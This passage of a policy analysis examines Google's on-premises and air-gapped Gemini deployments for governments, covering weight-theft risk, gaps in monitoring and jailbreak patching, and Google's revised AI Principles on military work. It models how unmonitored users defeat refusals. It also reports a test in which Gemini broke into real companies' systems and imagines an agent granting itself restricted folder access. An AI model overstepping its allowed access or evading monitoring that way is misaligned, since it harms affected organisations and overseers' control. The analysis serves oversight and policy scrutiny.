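| Advanced red-teaming | The ministry at the site; Google on a copy of the rack | Google, on a copy of the rack |
| Threat hunting and 24-hour incident response | The ministry or the partner | Nobody |

An insider risk team looks for employees who might steal or leak something. Google staff at headquarters can't see who enters the ministry's server room or logs in to the rack, but the ministry's security staff can. The ministry may also check its people more thoroughly than a company would, because it clears them to handle state secrets. These checks help find people who might betray the ministry, but they don't help Google if the ministry orders a loyal employee to copy the model.

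Reviewing the training data means looking for signs of tampering, for example by someone who wanted a hidden signal to make the model misbehave. Google can finish the review before the model leaves its own systems, so it doesn't matter where the rack is. If the ministry later tunes the model on its own records, only the ministry can check those records.

Sandboxing means opening untrusted material in an isolated environment, so that any malicious code in it can't reach the rest of the system. Google can build this into the software it supplies. But if the ministry connects an agent that reads files from a seized laptop, the ministry has to isolate those files itself.

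In red-teaming, friendly specialists behave like attackers to find weaknesses. Google could buy the same hardware, put it in a laboratory and give its red team every advantage the ministry has, including physical access. This may be the best way to test whether a customer could extract the weights. A laboratory test wouldn't reveal a careless guard or a badly configured network at the real site.

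Threat hunters search for intruders who have got past the defenses, so they need current logs and someone on duty at night. The partner could provide both. Google would find out about an intruder only if the partner or the ministry told it, and secrecy rules might limit what they could tell it.

Of the six, Google can complete only the training data review without help, at least until the ministry tunes the model. The ministry and its partner could probably do the rest well enough to stop a criminal group. Level 2+ doesn't cover theft by the ministry itself, because the measures it adds address insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The rack could therefore meet level 2+ while the people best placed to take the weights face few obstacles beyond the hardware's own protection.

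### How the customer's building compares with Google's

An air gap prevents someone in another country from copying the weights over the internet, which is the most convenient way to steal them. A thief would have to get into the building, or recruit someone who works there, and carry the file out. Classified sites restrict who can enter and what they can bring, and may well be better guarded than a commercial data center. The separation isn't complete, because Google Cloud has staff carry software in on portable drives, which can also carry data out.

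Each new site adds a copy of the weights without removing Google's own. A thief needs only one copy, so the total risk can be considerable even if each site is well guarded. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1% chance per year of having its copy stolen, independently of the others. With 20 sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

It is less clear how likely a customer is to steal the model. Foreign governments such as Singapore's already have access to Gemini on GDC, but there is no public sign that any of them has tried to extract it. A government that did so would risk losing access to future models and damaging its relations with the United States. In return, it could run the model on as many machines as it liked, without safeguards and after the contract ended. Those gains would be small for an older Gemini Flash model, which many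 GDC customers have, but much larger for a model that could find and exploit flaws in another country's networks.

Google DeepMind says that "security infrastructure at Google" undergoes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. This probably includes the software Google writes for GDC, but the phrase, read literally, doesn't cover the ministry's server room or the partner's staff. Governments test their sites too, but mainly to protect their own data, and a ministry has little reason to test whether it could steal Google's model weights.

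### When Google can call other security "adequate"

Google can release a model below the recommended security level if it judges the security of the weights "adequate". For example, the existing measures may match or exceed the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks, or the benefits of releasing the weights openly may outweigh the dangers. The same wording applies to research models, so levels 3 and 4 are recommendations too.

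There are good reasons for some flexibility. A rack with no network connection doesn't need every security measure that a cloud service does. If anyone can download an equally capable model, guarding Google's copy prevents little harm. Google also argues that its recommendations are of limited use to society unless the whole industry follows them.

The comparison with other models could also weaken security over time. Driggers expects other AI companies to offer their models on customers' premises soon, and NVIDIA has a design ready for them. If one company accepts weak protection at such sites, a second can cite the first as evidence that its own protection is adequate, and Google can cite both. None of them would have to show that its protection could stop a theft.

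Google would need a safety case before it sold the model in the example, but the framework requires that case only for deployment mitigations, such as monitoring and trained refusals, and not for the security of the weights. Google could decide that the air gap and the ministry's guards make up for the missing parts of level 2+, which might be true against outside thieves. The framework doesn't require Google to consider the ministry as a separate threat.

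## Preventing misuse when Google cannot see prompts or users

Protecting the weights doesn't stop an authorized user from asking Gemini for something dangerous, so Google relies on deployment mitigations to prevent this kind of misuse. The Frontier Safety Framework gives six examples of mitigations that Google DeepMind may apply once a model reaches a misuse threshold. Google can build some of them into the model before delivery, but others require Google to see users' prompts or control their accounts.

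### The six safeguards in each location

- Safety training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company uses both example answers and a system of rewards to bring its models into line with its safety policies.
- Monitoring means checking prompts and answers for signs of misuse.
- Account moderation means warning, restricting or suspending the people or organizations responsible.
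- Jailbreak detection and patching means finding prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, then changing the model or its filters so that those prompts stop working.
- User verification means checking who people are before giving them access.
- Bug bounties are payments to outside researchers who report weaknesses.

In the table, "documented" means Google has described the point publicly, and "inferred" means it follows from how the arrangement works. A safeguard that is "fixed until the next update" works, but Google can't adapt it before then.

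| Safeguard | Google's cloud | GDC connected | GDC air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Works (documented) | Fixed until the next update (inferred) | Fixed until the next update (inferred) |
| Monitoring | Works, with less human review under some contracts (documented) | Depends on the customer (inferred) | Depends on the customer (inferred) |
| Account moderation | Works (documented) | Depends on the customer, though Google could probably stop the whole server (inferred) | Depends on the customer (inferred) |
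| Jailbreak detection | Works (inferred) | Depends on the customer (inferred) | Depends on the customer (inferred) |
| Jailbreak patching | Works (inferred) | Fixed until the next update (inferred) | Fixed until the next update (inferred) |
| User verification | Depends on the customer for individual officials (inferred) | Depends on the customer (documented) | Depends on the customer (documented) |
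| Bug bounties | Work (inferred) | Absent for the site itself; fixes arrive with updates (inferred) | Absent for the site itself; fixes arrive with updates (inferred) |

Of the safeguards against misuse, safety training holds up best outside Google's cloud, because the refusals are part of the weights. But Google warns its cloud customers that motivated attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks. A customer can also weaken the refusals by tuning the model, even unintentionally. Google promises in its service terms for air-gapped GDC not to access or use a customer's tuned version of the model. This protects the customer's data but also keeps Google from checking whether the tuned version still refuses what the original refused.

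Patches take longer to arrive. Under the same terms, a customer must install each new software release within 30 days of hearing about it, unless Google operates the site. Google has released updates for its portable appliance about every ten weeks. If the large racks follow a similar schedule, a fix that just misses one release could take about 100 days to reach a site. A fix that needs new weights could take even longer, because Google's terms set the deadline only for "Software", which they list separately from "Google Models".

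During those weeks, an official could read about a jailbreak at home and use it at work, even though it no longer worked in Google's cloud. Bug bounties have the same weakness, because a flaw found in the hosted version is probably in the GDC copy too, where the fix has to wait for an update. Outside researchers also can't test the ministry's own setup, such as the tools it has connected to an agent.

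On a connected server, the customer manages individual accounts, so Google can't suspend a single analyst's account. It could probably stop the whole server by disabling the customer's cloud project, but it would be reluctant to cut off a ministry because of one person.

Google cannot turn Gemini off remotely at an air-gapped site, so a suspension there is only a legal notice. Google's terms let it suspend a customer immediately if it suspects the customer of extracting parts of the model or using it to build a competing product. For other kinds of misuse, Google would presumably rely on its main agreement with the customer.

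Monitoring has gaps even in Google's cloud. Many government customers are probably exempt from prompt logging, and Google says its safety classifiers don't run on inputs or outputs above a certain length.

### Safety filters on GDC

Google explains in detail how safety filters work in its own cloud, but publishes very little about how they work on GDC. The cloud filters have two layers. One layer, described in Google's guide for app developers, *Understand and configure safety settings*, protects against severe harms such as cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and child exploitation. It is always active, and customers can't change it.

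Customers can adjust the second layer, which covers harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The software scores how likely a text is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, and the customer chooses the score at which to block it. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists "OFF" as one of the options.

Google's *Safety settings* explains that an application can send filter settings to the hosted model with a request. For the connected server, the sample requests in Google's *Create and manage endpoints* include the model's name and the messages, but no filter settings. The samples may omit some options, so customers may still be able to adjust the filters. Possibly only Google can set them, or the connected version has no adjustable filters.

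Google Cloud's overview of generative AI on the air-gapped platform doesn't mention filters either. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that Gemini on GDC had built-in tools for detecting harmful content, but didn't say who could change them.

The copies of Gemini on GDC may not have all of the always-active protections. Google says "all Gemini models" have them, but it says this in a guide to its hosted service, where some of the protection may come from separate software on Google's machines. If so, a GDC copy has that protection only if Google ships the software with it.

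Who can change a filter on GDC probably depends on where the filter runs. On a connected server, attestation should make it hard for a customer to change a filter inside the protected virtual machine. The same could be true of an air-gapped rack if an equally strict check runs there. The customer controls any filter outside the protected virtual machine, such as one in a ministry's own chat page. Google can also loosen a filter itself, and its contract for classified networks reportedly obliges it to help loosen filters on request.

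Google's terms for air-gapped deployments require customers to follow its Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI, even where its filters may not apply. If Google learns about misuse, the policy gives it grounds to object.

### Why monitoring matters

A simple calculation shows how much protection monitoring can add to refusals. Suppose someone keeps trying to jailbreak a model, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Monitoring detects each attempt with probability d, and the user loses access as soon as one is detected.

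After one attempt, there are three possibilities. The user has succeeded, with probability p. Or the attempt failed and monitoring caught it, so the user is out. Or the attempt failed and nobody noticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the user is back where they started. If P is the chance of ever succeeding, then P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P, which gives

P = p / (p + d − pd).

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.2, P is 0.01 / 0.208, or 4.8%, and the user makes about five attempts on average before succeeding or being detected. Without detection, the model is equally good at refusing, but the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%.

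These values of p and d are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to several other assumptions:

| Situation, with p = 0.01 | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20% detection, immediate suspension | 4.8% |
| 5% detection, immediate suspension | 16.8% |
| 20% detection, and the user moves through ten accounts | 39% |
| 20% detection, but 50 more attempts before suspension | 42% |
| No detection, 500 attempts | 99.3% |

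The slow suspension is especially relevant to GDC. A ministry that reads its logs once a month may detect as many attempts as Google would, but the user may have succeeded long before anyone checks the logs. The ten accounts show why monitoring should be paired with user verification, since suspending a user achieves little if they can sign up again.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is unrealistic. Some people are much better at jailbreaking than others, and some requests may be impossible to get past the model. Suppose that one user in ten has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have none. The average chance is still 1%, but without monitoring only about 10% of users ever succeed, however long they try. With a 20% chance of detection per attempt, 3.6% do. Monitoring therefore cuts the number of successes to about a third, whereas in the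 first example it cut them to a twentieth. But users also learn from failed attempts, so the formula would understate the danger of a long unmonitored series of attempts.

### Do vetted users and small sites make up for it?

Officials at a classified site have passed background checks, and few are likely to want help with a biological weapon, so there should be fewer attempts. Google DeepMind relies on a similar argument when it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against "insider misuse" at its current thresholds. But "insiders" probably means Google's own employees, and Google can presumably monitor the systems they use.

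Vetting is also less useful against someone who has taken over an official's account. To use the connected version, an application gets a digital pass from a machine on the local network. Each pass works for 12 hours, so an intruder who copied one could send prompts until it expired. And vetting doesn't stop an official from misusing the model on a superior's orders.

Under the framework, Google can count a small, private deployment as less risky, and the calculation above gives a rough idea of how much size should matter. A determined user is about 21 times as likely to succeed without monitoring as with it (99.3% against 4.8%). If users everywhere are equally likely to try, 200 unmonitored analysts would produce about as many successes as 4,100 monitored ones. GenAI.mil has well over a million users, so a single small site without monitoring would add less risk than a platform of that size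 with good monitoring.

This supports the framework's treatment of scope, at least for one site. But the risk from many small sites adds up. Twenty sites with 200 analysts each would be equivalent to more than 80,000 monitored users, even if Google approved each site as a small deployment. Officials at such sites may also have secret information or tools that make each success more harmful. Google's residual risk assessment should reflect that people at an air-gapped site get more chances to defeat the safeguards.

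Customers can also keep their own logs. Google's *Audited components* lists Vertex AI, the platform that serves generative models, among the air-gapped services with audit records. The connected version also has audit logging. An audit record typically shows which account used a service and when, but it may not include the prompt. Without the prompt, an investigator can't tell an attempted jailbreak from a request to summarize a report.

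A ministry that logs prompts has an advantage over Google because it knows its employees' jobs. If a specialist asks Gemini how to exploit a flaw in a router, the ministry can check whether that person had orders to test the router, while Google would have to ask the ministry. But the ministry sees only its own users, whereas Google can notice the same new jailbreak in several customers' accounts and fix it for all of them. The logs also offer no protection if the ministry itself has decided to break Google's rules.

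### Incidents that nobody reports to Google

Google DeepMind may update its safeguards and safety cases based on "post-market monitoring", but only if it hears about problems. The *Progress Report* lists sources for this monitoring, including user feedback, logs, social media posts and tips from trusted partners. It describes how misuse is detected only for consumer products. Of the sources listed, probably only a trusted partner could tell Google about problems at a classified site.

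Google may mistake a lack of reports for a lack of misuse. Under the framework, it can consider how often people have misused similar models, and it may accept weaker safeguards if misuse seems rare. If 20 incidents occur at air-gapped sites in a year and each has a 10% chance of reaching Google, there is a 12% chance (0.9^20) that Google hears of none of them.

The air-gapped terms require customers to promptly tell Google about any unauthorized access to or use of the software they learn of. Customers must also report security breaches that expose or alter the software or models, and cooperate with Google's investigation. These rules clearly cover a stolen copy of the weights or an intruder who uses the model.

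It is less clear whether they cover an authorized analyst who gets instructions for making a nerve agent. Google licenses the software only for uses that comply with the agreement, so a lawyer could argue that prohibited use is also unauthorized. A ministry's lawyer could reply that the analyst had permission to use the system and that the incident is a disciplinary matter. Even a ministry that wanted to report the incident might not be able to share the prompt, because it could be secret.

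Google would still learn about some jailbreaks from its other customers. If the same version of Gemini runs in its cloud, a jailbreak found there is evidence that the air-gapped copy is vulnerable too. Google stops getting this evidence when it retires that version from its cloud, and the evidence is of little use for a version that the customer has tuned.

A safety case for an air-gapped site would therefore have to rely mainly on tests that Google can finish before delivery. It could have an expiry date, after which Google would review the site again whether or not anyone had reported a problem. The framework lets Google choose its mitigations case by case, so it allows an expiry date but doesn't require one.

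### Agents that cause harm by themselves

Vetting is meant to keep out people with bad intentions, but a misaligned agent can cause harm that no user intended. Suppose a trustworthy analyst asks an agent to organize some files, and the agent gives itself access to a restricted folder because that makes the job easier. The analyst may never find out.

Google DeepMind has a separate list of example safeguards against misalignment: alignment training, limits on what the model can reach and do, auditing, and monitoring that reports suspicious behavior to people who can act on it. An air gap is a strong limit on what the model can reach, because an agent can't send data to the internet or attack a website without a connection. The agent can still reach any system the ministry has connected it to.

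A recent incident shows why that limit matters. In September 2026, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the testing firm Irregular had asked the model to attack a fictional company. Through human error, the fictional name overlapped with a real internet domain, and some test environments accidentally had internet access. Gemini guessed a password in one run and found exposed login details in two others. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and the company did not consider the behavior misalignment.

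A true air gap would have prevented all three break-ins. But a ministry's own network also contains passwords and valuable systems, and its staff can make configuration mistakes. Google may hear about such mistakes late or not at all. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that Irregular said it had notified the affected AI companies of the flaws in late July, around two months after the test. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. A ministry could use the same reasoning to keep an incident from Google.

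Some controls on agents don't need Google's staff. In its Chrome browser, Google uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to review an agent's planned actions and block those that don't match the user's intent. A person also has to confirm sensitive steps such as making payments or using passwords. Google could supply similar controls with an air-gapped rack, where they would work without a connection, but there is no public sign that it does.

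Such a critic would be a poor defense against misuse. It checks whether the agent is doing what the user wants, so it would probably not stop an agent that was helping a malicious user. A site needs separate controls for disobedient agents and malicious users, and it needs people to review the alerts. If an agent did something harmful in one task out of 100,000 and the site ran 1,000 tasks a day, the staff should expect a case about every 100 days, and they could easily stop paying attention in between.

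### Substitutes for Google's monitoring

Google and a government could replace some of what Google loses when it can't see prompts. The table compares five options.

| Substitute | What it could catch | Main weakness | Does Google use it on GDC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by the customer | Attempts by individual users, quickly if staff watch the alerts | The customer won't report or stop misuse that it has approved | Google supplies logging tools; whether customers use them to find misuse is not public |
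| Cleared Google staff on site | Suspicious patterns in logs, including some that the customer ignores | Secrecy rules may stop them from telling headquarters | Yes, to operate some sites; not known for misuse |
| Duties to report incidents | Whatever the customer notices | Useless if nobody looks, or if the customer hides the incident | Yes, for unauthorized use and security breaches; unclear for misuse by authorized users |
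| Aggregate statistics | Sudden rises in refusals or blocked prompts | They don't show what anyone asked | Performance figures from connected servers; nothing automatic from air-gapped ones |
| On-site audits | Repeated misuse, after the fact | The customer has to let the auditor read prompts | Not known |

Monitoring by the customer is the only option that can stop a user within minutes without involving Google. It would be more convincing if the people who read the alerts did not report to the managers of the staff they monitor. Google could also supply its misuse classifiers to run on site, so that a ministry wouldn't have to build them, but it has not said publicly whether it does.

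Cleared Google employees would know better than most officials what a jailbreak looks like, but they may not have access to prompts, especially where confidential computing is in use. Google would need the customer's consent for these employees to also monitor for misuse, and they would depend on that customer for continued access to the building.

Aggregate statistics reveal much less than prompts do. A monthly count of refusals could show Google that something had changed at a site, and a count for each risk area would show roughly what had changed. Governments may object even to this, since usage figures can be sensitive too. Delaying the figures by a few months would make them less revealing but also less useful for stopping misuse.

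Audits could be effective even if auditors read only a small share of the prompts. If an auditor reads a random 1% of the logged prompts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of 500 jailbreak attempts is 99.3%. The auditor would still have to recognize the attempt and would probably find it too late to prevent the harm. An audit would also miss a user who succeeded on the first try, or a customer that had deleted the relevant logs.

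Google may already have some right to check on customers. The main agreement has a provision called "Reporting Verification" which, judging by its name, lets Google verify what customers report. The air-gapped terms apply this provision to the customer's duty to protect the software and models through security measures such as locked rooms and access logs, so it may not entitle Google to look for misuse.

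Incident reports and statistics could also leave an air-gapped site together, without a network connection. Someone already has to visit the site with each update. That person could carry out a single page listing the number of blocked prompts, suspended accounts and known incidents, after the ministry had checked it for secrets.

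## The 2025 revision of Google's AI Principles and military work

Google uses filters and monitoring to stop people who break its rules, but these do not help it decide what the rules should forbid when the customer is an army acting within its own country's law. The Frontier Safety Framework leaves most questions about targeting and surveillance to Google's AI Principles. The Principles included a list of applications that Google would not build, such as weapons, until Google deleted the list in February 2025.

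### Project Maven and the first Principles

Project Maven used AI to analyze video from military drones, and Nolan (2026) describes this analysis as part of the Pentagon's targeting workflows. According to the AI Now Institute, concern spread inside Google after engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to the project in an internal blog post. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to pick out people to kill.

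In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract. Dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Researchers critical of Google also posted an open letter warning of "a dangerous alliance" between an industry that held personal data on people worldwide and one country's military (Fortune, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June, Pichai published the AI Principles.

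Palantir took over the work for the Pentagon, and it has since grown into a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Nolan says the protest made Google wary of defense projects in general. In the same year, Google dropped a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract after another staff protest, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

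The Principles never banned all military work. In the 2018 text, Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai didn't say how Google would be accountable for following the Principles.

### The two texts compared

The 2018 text listed seven objectives and then four kinds of application that Google would "not design or deploy". The February 2025 version, Google's *AI Principles*, has no such list of excluded applications. Its three headings are "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment", and "Collaborative progress, together".

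| Subject | 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No technologies likely to cause it; where the risk is material, only if benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Projects whose "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons | No weapons, or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Removed |
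| Surveillance | None "violating internationally accepted norms" | Removed |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose "contravenes" their widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms "to align with" user goals, social responsibility and those same principles |
| Human control | "appropriate human direction and control" | "appropriate human oversight" |
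| People affected by AI | Chances for "feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal"; "notice and consent" | "feedback mechanisms"; "Promoting privacy and security" |

In 2025 Google kept its test of weighing benefits against risks almost unchanged. The test is flexible because Google does the weighing itself and can count national security as a benefit. The 2018 principles also included outright refusals, which ruled out a weapon even if Google thought it would do more good than harm. The 2025 revision removed those refusals, so a weapon now only has to pass the test.

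In 2018, Google used the wording on international law and human rights to describe a class of technology it would refuse to build. In 2025, it listed them alongside "user goals" as things its oversight and due diligence should aim for, though a military user's goals may conflict with them. On a fair reading, the wording still rules some things out. For example, a weapon that couldn't distinguish soldiers from civilians would be hard to reconcile with the laws of war. But international law permits most weapons and a great deal of spying, so this wording can't replace the two clauses that Google removed.

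"Oversight" is also a looser word than "direction and control". A person who directs a system decides what it does, while an overseer may only watch it and step in when something looks wrong. Stepping in gets harder as the system gets faster. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said people can hardly check hundreds of AI-selected targets for errors in a short time, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. If three officers had two hours to review 300 proposed targets, each target would get 72 seconds. Google doesn't say in the Principles whether that would be "appropriate" oversight.

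### Google's reasons and its critics

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the revision in a post on 4 February 2025. They didn't mention weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the two versions of the principles to see what Google had removed. Jersey Evening Post (2025) was among the outlets that reported the missing section.

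Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. This is a reasonable objection to the old list, which judged a technology by its purpose, because the same model can draft emails and summarize drone footage. But Google could have addressed this by rewriting the list to cover uses, and it chose to delete the list instead.

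They also pointed to common standards from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies, which companies could now follow. Such standards are of limited help with military work. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for defense.

Only the third reason directly supports defense contracts. Google described a global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead in AI development, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security". Someone who accepts this has a reason to help democratic countries build weapons, but a weaker reason to drop the clause on surveillance, since Google wrote in the same post that respect for human rights should guide those democracies.

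Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International criticized the change within days. Human Rights Watch argued that it showed why voluntary guidelines can't replace binding law. Google's record supports that argument, since the company wrote the ban after a protest and removed it seven years later without needing anyone's permission.

Before the revision, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 urging the company to end its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In May 2026, DeepMind workers seeking union recognition demanded that Google restore the old pledge, Paul (2026) reported in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*. They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

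René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June 2026. He argued that the US government had repeatedly broken international law under the heading of "any lawful purpose". If he is right, a contract on those terms conflicts with both the words Google kept in the Principles and those it removed. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October over the company's existing military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

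These protests have had less effect than the one in 2018, when staff pressure ended a contract. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who also left in October, said employees are scared to speak out because their contracts forbid them to criticize Google publicly. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

### Which uses the 2018 text would have barred

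The revision matters a lot for some military uses and hardly at all for others.

The 2018 text would have allowed nearly all of the office work on GenAI.mil. Google had listed training, recruitment and defensive cyber work as acceptable military work, and filling in travel forms or drafting a report to Congress is even less connected to weapons. Google could therefore have sold Gemini for Government and joined GenAI.mil without changing its Principles.

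Intelligence analysis on an air-gapped system is harder to classify. The weapons clause wouldn't normally have applied to analysts using Gemini to translate intercepted documents or summarize reports. The surveillance clause might have, but only if the surveillance violated "internationally accepted norms", which Google didn't define. Governments routinely spy on one another, so an agency could have said that its work was normal. The clause would have been most useful against a customer that wanted to track journalists or an ethnic minority, because Google could have cited its own published rule to refuse the sale. It would have been much less useful after the sale, since Google can't see what people ask an air-gapped model.

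Even Maven is a borderline case under the 2018 text. Software that labels vehicles in drone video doesn't injure anyone, but if officers use the labels to choose what to bomb, it arguably helps to cause injury "directly". Before Google published the list, it had already announced that it would not renew the Maven contract, so it didn't have to apply the new rule to that decision.

Target selection comes closer to the ban. A tool that Google built to recommend people or buildings for attack would have failed the 2018 test, because its principal purpose would be to directly facilitate injury. The answer is less certain if an officer pastes intelligence reports into ordinary Gemini and asks for a list of targets. Gemini's principal purpose isn't to injure people, but the clause also covered a technology's "implementation", which could mean how a particular customer had set it up.

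In 2018 Google also promised to consider how closely a product was related to a harmful use, how unique it was, how large its effects would be, and whether Google was supplying a general tool, integrating it for the customer or building something custom. Under those criteria, Google would probably have accepted an officer using a standard chat window, but probably not a team of its engineers connecting Gemini to a targeting database. The 2025 text allows both if Google considers the human oversight appropriate and the benefits large enough. IBTimes UK cautions that the reporting on Google's military contracts doesn't establish that its models independently select targets.

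The 2018 text barred software that controls a weapon, such as a program that steers an armed drone toward a person. Google also said it was "not developing AI for use in weapons". Since 2025, Google can use its judgment to accept or decline such a project, and an employee who objects can no longer cite a sentence that forbids it.

Google was already supplying cloud services to militaries, including that of the United States, by 2024, before the 2025 revision, as GZERO Media noted. Google and Amazon share Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 to provide Israel with cloud and AI services. Google maintained that Nimbus was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. The company could sell general services to a defense ministry under the old rules as long as it could describe them as not intended for such work.

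### How Google applies the Principles

Google applies the Principles to its own decisions about what to build and sell. Customers don't sign them, so a defense ministry that used Gemini in a way that conflicted with the Principles would break a rule only if its contract prohibited that use.

Google has published more about how it reviews products than about how it reviews customers. Its February 2026 progress report describes expert reviews of AI launches, "guided by our AI Principles". A forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and other groups review the applications built on those models. A council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. A ministry's order for a model that Google released months ago is not a new launch, so it isn't clear that any of these groups would review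 the order.

Google doesn't name the people who carry out its separate review of public-sector contracts or say whether they can block a sale. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reported that other current and former employees were unsure how the commitments work in those settings.

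The rules that customers accept are in Google's terms of service and its Prohibited Use Policy. These rules can bind a government, since the standard terms for air-gapped GDC include the policy. But governments can avoid the standard terms, for example through a General Services Administration clause that overrides them or a contract that the Pentagon negotiates for itself.

These rules also probably wouldn't stop much military use. According to the progress report, Google's policies cover areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information, which are mostly risks that arise when the public uses its products. In the 2025 post, Hassabis and Manyika gave "illegal use of our services" as an example of what the terms prohibit. This could restrict a company that uses Gemini to commit fraud, but a government's own lawyers will usually have decided that a military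 operation is legal before it begins, and Google would have to contradict them to enforce this rule.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main limit with a government customer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | Google, by its own choice | Google can rewrite them and judges its own compliance |
| Contract review | Google, before it signs | No public account of who decides or how |
| Prohibited Use Policy | Customers whose contract includes it | A negotiated contract can change it, and Google may not see violations |
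| Ban on illegal use | Customers whose contract includes it | The government makes the first judgment about what is legal |

### The drone-swarm withdrawal

On 11 February 2026, Google told the government that it was dropping out of a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for technology that would let a commander control a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. Google had submitted its proposal a few weeks earlier, and it was among the successful submissions. The decision to withdraw followed an internal ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

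Google officially cited a different reason, a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a repost of the Bloomberg article. A spokesperson later said the company wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective" and didn't answer questions about an ethics review. The withdrawal disappointed some of the employees who had worked on the entry.

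The contest began with a task that looked fairly harmless, turning spoken commands such as "left" into digital instructions. Later stages were to include "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Under the 2018 text, Google would have had good grounds to refuse at least those stages. Other companies judged the contest differently. The Pentagon picked OpenAI, Palantir and xAI to compete. Anthropic concluded that its proposal didn't cross its red lines on autonomous weapons and applied, but wasn't selected.

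The episode is decent evidence that Google still reviews individual military projects on ethical grounds, a year after it removed the weapons clause. It also suggests that Google won't take every defense project it can get.

The withdrawal is weaker evidence about what the Principles require. The records show that the review came first, but the published account doesn't establish that the reviewers objected or which principle they applied. Google may have withdrawn because it did lack the staff. The review also seems to have come late, since Google had already submitted a proposal and advanced. A rule that plainly excluded weapons might have stopped the entry before anyone worked on it.

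One withdrawal also isn't enough to judge how strict the reviews usually are. Google says it evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year, but it doesn't publish how many it rejects for ethical reasons. Withdrawing from this one put little of Google's revenue at stake, because the Pentagon would pay all the winners at most $100 million in total.

The withdrawal became public on 28 April, just after reports that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to Google's models "stops short of" developing bespoke models for it, and called this a responsible approach. Hassabis and Manyika had made a similar distinction in 2025, writing that Google would consider whether a project needed bespoke research or relied on widely available technology.

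That line would explain why Google left the contest and signed the agreement. It limits what Google's engineers build, which Google can control, but puts few limits on what the Pentagon does with a general model. Another contractor with access to Gemini could try to connect it to drones, and a capable model might need little custom work to turn a spoken order into instructions. As general models improve, fewer military uses will need custom work, and the line will offer less protection.

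### What the Frontier Safety Framework leaves to the Principles

Google DeepMind presents the Frontier Safety Framework as a way to deploy models "consistent with our AI Principles". But a model that helped an air force choose targets might be far below a Critical Capability Level, and any objection would then have to be based on the Principles.

Google updated the framework and the Principles on the same day in February 2025. It made the framework more detailed, adding security recommendations, a procedure for preventing misuse and an approach to models that deliberately undermine human control. It replaced specific refusals in the Principles with general aims. Google now has detailed rules for dangers that arise from a model's capabilities, but much vaguer ones for harm that a government deliberately causes with a model that works as intended.

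The two documents also differ in how much public evidence they produce. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon contains test results that outsiders can criticize. There is no comparable public record of how Google weighed the benefits and risks of a military contract, and the ethics review of the drone-swarm entry became public only because Bloomberg's reporters saw internal records.

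## The April 2026 agreement on classified use of Gemini

On 27 April 2026, Google signed an amendment to its Pentagon contract that lets the Department of Defense use Gemini for classified work. The Information reported the terms the next day, but neither side has published the text. Google's revised AI Principles leave it to judge each military deal individually, so the reported terms are the best available evidence of what it will accept.

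### What Google and the Pentagon confirmed

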